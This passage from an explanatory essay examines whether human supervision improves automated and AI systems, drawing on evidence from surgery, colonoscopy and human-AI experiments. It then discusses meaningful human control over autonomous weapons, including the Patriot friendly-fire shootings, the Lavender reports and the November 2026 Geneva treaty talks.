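The formula leaves out the cost of the supervisor's time. It also assumes that catching an error prevents all of its harm, so an error that the supervisor notices too late should not count towards $c$. For fast machines, late detection alone can make $c$ very small.

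### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

The table treats $c$ as fixed, but supervisors may catch a smaller share of errors as the machine becomes more reliable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator was supposed to take over if something went wrong. Designers often automated everything they could because they thought people were unreliable, but left those same people to do whatever the designers could not automate.

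One of these leftover jobs is watching for rare faults, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Plants can add alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

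Some surgical tasks take no more than half an hour, so a surgeon watching a robot mill one bone may stay alert throughout. Lapses in attention are a more serious problem for a supervisor who watches routine operations all day, or several machines at once. Such a supervisor might also override fewer of the machine's correct steps, in which case supervision would do little good or harm.

Taking over from an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the timing and size of movements, so an operator who has only watched for years may control the process like a beginner. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their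 shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who has to act suddenly has no time to prepare this way, and the process is probably behaving unusually, so controlling it takes more skill than normal.

Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, judging those decisions is "an impossible task" for a human. This is too strong as a general rule, because it is often easier to recognise a bad result than to produce a good one. A surgeon who could never match a robot's stitches can still see that it is about to stitch the wrong piece of bowel. Supervisors may also have information that the machine lacks, such as a patient's allergy or earlier operation. But she is right about decisions that a person can assess only by repeating a calculation that the computer does better.

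### Automation bias and distrust

Even an alert supervisor may miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a 2026 position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, suggests that doctors may defer to an algorithm because its recommendation seems more objective or easier to defend than their own judgement. According to the paper, the risk is greater for inexperienced doctors and under time pressure.

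Training alone will not remove automation bias if the bias comes partly from people wanting to be able to defend their decisions. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software may have to explain why, while one who follows it can blame the software. Automation bias is also a concern with weapons such as the Patriot missile system, whose errors killed allied aircrew in 2003.

People can also trust a machine too little, and Agler lists rejecting its recommendations among the risks of autonomous medical devices. Automation bias lowers $c$ because the supervisor lets errors through, while distrust raises $f$ because the supervisor overrides correct steps. Warning supervisors that the machine can be wrong may reduce automation bias but increase distrust, so they need to know *when* it is likely to be wrong.

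### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of whether people improve on a machine's results. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The AI systems are now old, so the results are best read as history, but they are still informative about how people use advice.

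On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' $g$).

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
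| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |

The third row is the strongest evidence for the premise that supervision does not help. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Where the AI was better than the person, the person usually made the results worse.

Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. People must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the other, the same researchers asked people to identify birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

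This counts against having a person supervise a machine that is much better than they are. But results varied widely around the average, and many of the participants were students or online workers, not experts with years of practice. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, which includes a lot of robotic surgery. Only three experiments divided the work sensibly, by giving people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their results were better than the average ($g = 0.22$), but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

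Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They reanalysed the 74 papers reporting these experiments and found that participants typically had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback.

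When people got explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better ($g = 0.30$), although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues accept that their evidence is only correlational.

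This finding is hard to apply to surgery. Feedback helps people learn if it is quick and accurate, but a surgeon may not know for years whether a cancer has returned, and even then cannot tell which decision was responsible. Bleeding or a leaking stitch gives faster feedback, so surgeons may learn when to trust a robot's stitches much sooner than they learn when to trust its judgement about where a tumour ends.

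People and machines can also make decisions together without one supervising the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the two made different errors that partly cancelled out. So a person can add information even when the machine is better on average. However, it is much harder to combine two opinions about a movement that a robot is already making than about a written case.

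### Unaided detection in colonoscopy

Handing over decisions could also make people worse at making them, which is called deskilling. Supervisors who lose the skill to spot errors become less useful, so handing over decisions might itself make it true that supervision does not help.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist steers a flexible camera through the bowel and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen, but the endoscopist still moves the camera and decides what to remove. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth.

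Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

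Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support.

The study's design leaves room for other explanations. The comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been busier. The researchers had no data on how long they spent looking at the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because inspection time could significantly affect detection.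 The patients also differed between the periods, although the fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these matter more for cancer.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. The study covered 5,013 examinations by 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish rates.

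| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, during the months when they also used AI |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

Both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. That would make it more a lapse of attention than a lost skill. It would still be dangerous if the AI failed during an examination, because the endoscopist would have no time to readjust.

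The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. The inexperienced endoscopists gained up to two years of practice during it, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The evidence for the experienced group is stronger because that group did more than 1,000 examinations in each phase.

The evidence that AI deskills doctors is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. But three months or even two years is short compared with a career, and none of these endoscopists had handed over the whole task.

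### Trainees who get less practice

Deskilling affects people who already have a skill, but a trainee may never acquire it in the first place. Bainbridge noticed that the first supervisors of automated plants were former manual operators, and warned that later generations would lack that experience.

This can happen even when the machine makes no surgical decisions, as in robotic surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites, and also interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. Trainees learned open surgery well by gradually doing more of the operation, but robotic surgery greatly limited their role. According to UC Santa Barbara, his university at the time, Beane estimated that they got "ten to twenty times less practice". A likely reason is that a surgeon at a console can control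 the camera and several instruments alone, so the trainee's participation is optional.

Researchers can now use the da Vinci robot's records to measure how much of an operation trainees perform. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 lung operations performed at an American hospital with separate consoles for the surgeon and the trainee. Senior trainees accounted for 15% of the distance the instruments travelled and 23% of their active time. For junior trainees, the figures were about 0% and 2%. Senior trainees did the least in the riskiest step, freeing the artery to the lung.

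These are low numbers for people close to independent practice, but the robot may not be the main cause. The study had no comparison with operations done without a robot, and half of the senior trainees were training in another specialty. Guo and colleagues also cite records from US veterans' hospitals, where trainees were the main surgeon in only 3.7% of chest operations in 2004 and 0.5% by 2019. Trainees already had little independence in 2004, though the further decline coincided with the spread of robots in chest surgery.

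Robotic surgery does not seem to be harder to learn than keyhole surgery. In a randomised trial, *Shortening surgical training through robotics* (Gall, Alrawashdeh and colleagues, 2020), surgical trainees practised for six hours on either a robotic or a keyhole simulator and then performed three tasks on cadavers. The robotic group scored a median of 27 out of 30, against 18 for the keyhole group. The difficulty for trainees is getting time at the console during real operations.

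Trainees who learn mainly on the robot may also be less prepared to operate without it. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review of robotic gallbladder surgery, reports concern that they will not acquire basic keyhole skills. This matters for safety because, if the robot breaks down, the team must finish the operation without it.

### The human-centred reply

Supporters of human-centred AI can accept most of this evidence and still argue that human supervision can help. They can agree that a person who watches a reliable machine for hours and has a second to react will probably add little, but argue that designers can give people a better job. They suggest better displays, fewer but more meaningful decisions, practice without the machine and real authority to stop it. The evidence that these measures work is uneven.

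#### Displays

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that explanations help mainly when people can also find out whether the AI was right. A surgical robot could therefore record its predictions and compare them with what happened, so that surgeons could learn which situations it handles badly.

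Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. A computer that compensates for a growing fault without alerting the operator can hide the fault until nobody can control it. For a surgical robot, this means displaying how much force it is using to hold an instrument in place, as well as showing that the instrument is still in place. She based this recommendation on engineering experience and did not test it.

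Keeping people physically involved may work better than giving them a screen to watch. Drivers in George and colleagues' simulator reacted faster when they shared the steering, which modestly supports a similar design in surgery.

#### Fewer decisions

Asking a person to approve every step creates many chances to override a correct one, so it is better to ask only when the person is likely to help. Suppose that a machine makes five errors in 10,000 steps, and its software flags 200 steps as uncertain, including four of the five errors. With the same illustrative values as before, a supervisor who checked every step would prevent $2.5H$ of harm and cause about $10H$. One who checked only the flagged steps would prevent $2H$ and cause about $0.2H$. Checking only the flagged steps would therefore make supervision useful instead of harmful, without any improvement in the machine or the supervisor's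 skill.

This depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty, and a learned model may give a wrong answer with high confidence for a patient unlike any in its training data. Designers can also choose some checkpoints in advance, such as the moment before an irreversible cut. The surgeon could mark the duct before seeing which structure the software had picked, and the robot would stop if the two choices differed. This would make use of the independent errors that made the combined diagnoses more accurate, and it would prevent the surgeon from simply accepting the software's answer.

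Experiments on dividing surgical tasks between people and AI are encouraging but early. Colan and colleagues describe a simulation in which people and AI together completed every trial, with fewer collisions when the person held the tissue and the AI controlled the cutting tool. Many surgeons would expect almost the reverse, which is a good reason to test divisions of work instead of assuming that the person should always do the riskiest part.

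#### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if this is impractical. The European transplant society similarly recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. Such practice may not be enough. In the Polish study, endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after their centres introduced it, yet their detection rate fell. If the cause was reduced attention, they needed feedback on their unaided results as well as practice.

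Trainees are a different case because they need to practise in the first place. A second console lets a trainer and trainee swap control easily, according to *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, a 2026 review. But trainees at Guo and colleagues' hospital did little even with two consoles, so someone also has to assign trainees particular steps and check that they do them. At that hospital, operations in which trainees did more were not significantly longer or more expensive, though patients lost slightly more blood. The sample was small, but the result suggests that hospitals could give trainees more practice with acceptable drawbacks.

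Practice can also conflict with the current patient's interests, because a surgeon who switches off a better machine to practise may perform a slightly worse operation. Simulators avoid this conflict and are a good way to rehearse rare emergencies. But Bainbridge pointed out that they cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so operators need to learn general strategies as well as fixed responses. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

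#### Authority to stop

A person who can stop the machine without asking permission can act sooner, and a stop often does less harm than a wrong correction. In the formula, a robot that can pause safely has a small $h$, which makes supervision worthwhile even when the robot rarely errs. The surgeon also has to be free to use this authority, because a hospital that criticises every unnecessary stop will teach its staff not to stop the robot.

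Some practical evidence suggests that a human backup works when the failure is obvious. When a loose cable cut off the remote surgeon in Brazil, everyone knew at once that the robot had stopped responding, and the surgeon at the bedside could take over. The error would be much harder to catch if the robot kept moving smoothly towards the wrong duct.

For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, rather than human authority. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

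## Military force and meaningful human control

Navies already follow Bainbridge's advice to automate the response to emergencies that develop within seconds. When a missile approaches a warship, an automatic gun can detect it and shoot it down before a sailor could approve the shot. But this response is a use of lethal force, and a false alarm can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Armed forces can also attack with weapons that select their own targets. In an attack, people usually have more time to decide, and the harm is intended.

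### The decisions in an attack

An attack involves several decisions, which different people may make hours or days apart. The table compares a drone that an operator flies by remote control with an autonomous weapon that a commander sends to search an area for enemy vehicles.

| Decision | Remote-controlled drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the aim, such as stopping an armoured column | Commander | Commander |
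| Choosing the weapon, time and area | Commander and staff | Commander and staff, who also choose the type of target |
| Identifying the target | Operator, from video and other intelligence | Weapon, by comparing sensor readings with a stored profile |
| Releasing force | Operator | Weapon, some time after a person launches it |
| Aborting | Operator, while the radio link works | Operator, if there is a link and someone is watching; otherwise only the weapon |

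An autonomous weapon takes over the tasks of identifying the target and releasing force, and often the decision to abort. The person who launches it knows, for example, that it will attack a certain kind of vehicle in a certain valley that afternoon, but not which vehicle it will hit, or exactly when and where.

Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but it lands within a minute or two near a point that someone chose. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, may search for hours. In that time, soldiers may surrender or a bus may drive into the area. A robot can mill bone to an approved plan because the bone stays as it was on the scan, but people and vehicles on a battlefield can move after an attack is approved.

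Limits on a weapon's search time and area determine how much the commander decides. A commander who launches a weapon that may search ten square kilometres of open sea for twenty minutes decides almost everything about what it attacks, but decides very little if the weapon may search a city for six hours.

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This second duty depends on someone noticing the problem, and there may be nobody who can do so when an autonomous weapon has no radio link.

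### Two conditions for meaningful control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, and not only machines, effectively determine and answer for a use of force or another grave act. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. It argued that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who just presses a button whenever a computer prompts them does not have meaningful control.

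This still leaves open when people *effectively* determine what happens. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to people and machines together, and arrived at two conditions:

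1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
2. **Tracing.** We can trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

One way to test tracking is to ask what would happen if the reasons were different. Suppose a weapon is approaching an ammunition lorry that the commander would want to spare if children climbed onto it. The system tracks that reason if and only if the children's presence would lead the weapon or its operator to call off the strike.

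Neither condition requires a person in the loop, so an unsupervised weapon could in principle satisfy both. A weapon could also fail both even if its operator approves every shot. This is an advantage over definitions that require only that someone pressed a button, but it also makes the conditions hard to apply. A commander's reasons to win quickly may conflict with the reasons to protect civilians. Two governments could accept the tracking condition and still disagree about most weapons because they disagree about which reasons are relevant.

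Tracing can fail because knowledge is divided. The engineer understands the software and the commander understands the battlefield, but perhaps neither can predict how the software will behave there. This may create a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

### The American formula

The United States prefers the term "human judgment" to "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

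American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since no single level of judgement suits every weapon. They have also said that human judgement can consist of broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. On this view, a person may have exercised enough judgement by the time the weapon is launched.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This resembles the tracking condition, but with intentions instead of moral reasons. A weapon that carried out an order to destroy a village would serve the commander's intention but fail to track the moral reasons against destroying it. The directive separately requires users to obey the law of war, which forbids such an order,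 but this requirement constrains the commander more than the design of the weapon.

The directive is more specific than the philosophers' conditions in some ways. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Because it is a department policy, the department can change it without consulting anyone outside the government.

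The 2023 version seems to have remained in force at least until the middle of 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update, which suggests the Pentagon had not yet replaced them. Its plans for using such weapons have moved faster. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

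### Missile defence and the Patriot shootings

A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 67 seconds after appearing over the horizon 20 km away. At three times that speed, it takes 22 seconds. Guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx fire when the missile is within a kilometre or two, so they have only a few seconds to stop it. In automatic mode, the Phalanx detects, tracks and shoots without anyone approving the shot.

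Such a gun can still be under meaningful human control. Very few things fly straight at a warship at that speed, so on the open sea during a war the gun will respond to almost exactly the things its crew would want it to. The captain who switches it on can understand and answer for what it does.

The US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

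In March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. A British military inquiry found several contributing causes, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, the battery's lack of full communications with other units, and a probable fault in the Tornado's identification signal.

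In April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former soldier and Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the system was set to fire automatically, so it fired when an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready.

The soldiers who shot down the Tornado were in the loop, but they had little information apart from what the software gave them. Automation bias may explain part of the mistake, but the number of friendly aircraft also matters. A 2005 US Defense Science Board report compared nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks with 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would be for friendly aircraft.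 This is only an illustration, because many of those flights never came near a Patriot, but it shows how a system with a very low error rate can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where someone has to decide whether to fire.

The Patriot failed the tracking condition in both shootings. Everyone involved had an overwhelming reason not to shoot down their own side's aircraft, but the system did not respond to that reason. It is also doubtful that the system met the tracing condition, since the Defense Science Board found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

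We have to assess meaningful human control for each use of a weapon, because we can't certify a weapon as controllable in every use. For example, a ship's gun and a Patriot battery may be equally automated, but operators may have meaningful control over the gun in an empty sea and lack it over the battery in a crowded sky.

### A drone that loses its radio link

Remote-controlled drones depend on a radio signal, which an enemy can jam. Before launch, someone has to decide what the drone will do if it loses the signal:

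- It can fly home, circle until the signal returns, or crash without exploding.
- It can continue towards a target that the operator had already chosen.
- It can search for a target by itself.

The responses in the first group leave the decision to attack with people but may cause the mission to fail. A drone that continues to a chosen target is much like an ordinary guided missile. The operator has identified the target and decided to attack it, and has lost only the ability to abort. Losing that ability matters less if impact is five seconds away than if it is ten minutes away.

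If the drone starts to search for its own target, it takes over identifying the target and releasing force because of something the enemy did. Directive 3000.09 forbids weapons that it classifies as semi-autonomous from selecting and attacking targets, when communications fail, that an authorised person has not already selected. A weapon that has passed review as fully autonomous may do so.

A drone's planned response to a lost signal may matter more for human control than anything in the control room. If jamming cuts off nine drones in ten before they reach the target, a drone designed to search for targets on its own is in practice an autonomous weapon, even though it has an operator. In telesurgery, the bedside surgeon takes over when the connection fails. A drone over enemy territory has no one nearby to take over, so once the signal is lost, people can control it only through what they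 decided before launch.

### Approving targets in bulk

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the article, the main check was whether the target was a man, and the army knew that about a tenth of the software's identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently.

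If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every attack. But at 20 seconds each, an officer can approve 180 targets an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes. Checking that the target is a man catches an error only when the software has picked a woman. It can't reveal that a man shares a militant's name or has a militant's old phone.

This arrangement fails the tracking condition because the most important reason against an attack, that the person is not a fighter, can hardly affect the decision. It also makes tracing difficult, because the officer who approved the target could not have known about the mistake. It makes more sense to hold responsible the people who accepted the error rate and set the pace.

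Armed forces could measure whether such checks work. If an audit shows that 10% of recommendations are wrong and officers reject only 1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. To catch more, officers would need to see the evidence behind each recommendation and have time to compare it with other sources. That would slow the process, and speed is a major reason for using such software.

### Arguments for letting weapons decide

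#### Speed

A person who has to approve each shot is too slow to stop a missile that arrives in seconds. This is a convincing argument for automating the decision to fire when defending against missiles, shells and swarms of drones. It is much weaker for attacks on people or buildings, where the attacker usually chooses when to strike and could wait for a person's approval.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that an enemy with faster weapons may leave no time to wait for a human decision. They may be right, but if both sides follow this reasoning, neither may be able to stop an accidental clash from escalating. Scharre compares this to sudden crashes in financial markets, where trading programs react to one another faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but no comparable authority can halt fighting on a battlefield.

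#### Jamming

A weapon that does not need a radio link keeps working when the enemy jams radio signals. In Ukraine this has been a powerful reason to automate the last part of a drone's flight. But both armies there have also flown drones that an operator controls through a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect. The fibre can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range, so it does not help with distant targets. Jamming is therefore a better argument for autonomy in long-range weapons than in short-range ones. Even a long-range weapon can continue to a target that someone chose before the link failed.

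#### Fewer soldiers at risk

Removing soldiers from danger is a serious benefit, but remote control already provides most of it. The main further benefits of autonomy are that one person can send out many weapons and fewer operators have to stay near the front, where the enemy hunts for them. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that governments may go to war more readily if they expect to lose fewer of their own soldiers, and that more of the burden would then fall on civilians. This objection also applies to remote-controlled weapons, so it does not specifically support keeping the decision to fire with people.

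#### Compliance with the law

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

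Soldiers do commit crimes, and critics of autonomous weapons sometimes compare the machines with an ideal soldier who rarely exists. But a machine without fear or anger can still misidentify fighters. Fighters without uniforms look like civilians, so they are harder to identify than tanks, which have a distinctive shape. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are no longer lawful targets, and recognising them may depend on interpreting a gesture. Attackers also have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sensors cannot measure this, and people often disagree about it.

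The argument also supports a more limited machine than the one Arkin has in mind. If the worry is that frightened or angry soldiers shoot when they should not, the machine could work like Shneiderman's interlocks, able to block a shot but leaving the decision to fire with a person. This would prevent some crimes without letting a machine start an attack, although a soldier could die if the machine wrongly blocked a shot.

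Together, the arguments make a good case for automatic missile defence and a much weaker one for weapons that search for people. The case for weapons that search for ships, radars or tanks falls in between and depends largely on how many civilians are nearby.

### The review conference of November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal.

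In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts on autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Under a Dutch chair, the experts wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

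The parties had to choose their next step at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

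The table gives the main positions, largely as the legal news service Jurist describes them.

| Party | Aim | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms, with no mandate for a binding treaty | Preferred non-binding norms to immediate prohibitions |
| Russia | No mandate to negotiate | Existing law already covers these weapons, and talks must also respect states' defence interests |
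| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | The laws of war were not designed for automated targeting |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | An immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules | People must keep meaningful control over the use of force |

The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, is not a state and has no vote. Since 2021 it has recommended bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and on those that target people. It wants limits on the rest, including the types of target, the duration and area of use, and use where civilians are present. Midway through the conference, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve human control.

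A treaty had wide support, but not enough to meet the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, although Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Negotiations over the final text ran into the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account and is openly critical of the result. Supporters first gave up a firm commitment to a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. By about 2 a.m. the text still included an offer to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and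 restrictions was gone.

The expert group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. The parties will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward in a press release. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the release alongside a much gloomier news report. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

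The new mandate is a small advance on the one from 2023. The experts are now to draft an instrument rather than just its elements, but its legal status remains undecided, and Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty outside the CCW could pass without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless it joined.

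Russia is right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. A commander who sends one into a crowded market breaks the law. But the law does not specify how much of an attack a person has to decide. One state can hold that a commander need only choose the weapon and the area, while another insists that a person identify each target, and both can claim to follow the same rules. Settling that disagreement would be the main benefit of a treaty.

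### What Trump and Xi agreed

While the diplomats were meeting in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had nevertheless agreed on military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

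The second statement is much weaker than the first. If a general orders an offensive, a human has been involved in launching it, even if thousands of drones then choose their own targets. Being involved may mean spending only 20 seconds on a name. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An earlier agreement was clearer because it covered a single decision. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

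Bessent's remarks are consistent with what American diplomats were doing in Geneva that week. A general principle of human involvement, like "appropriate levels of human judgment", lets each government decide how much is enough, which a binding protocol might not. The president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, took a firmer line on 24 November, telling the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

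### Patients and targets

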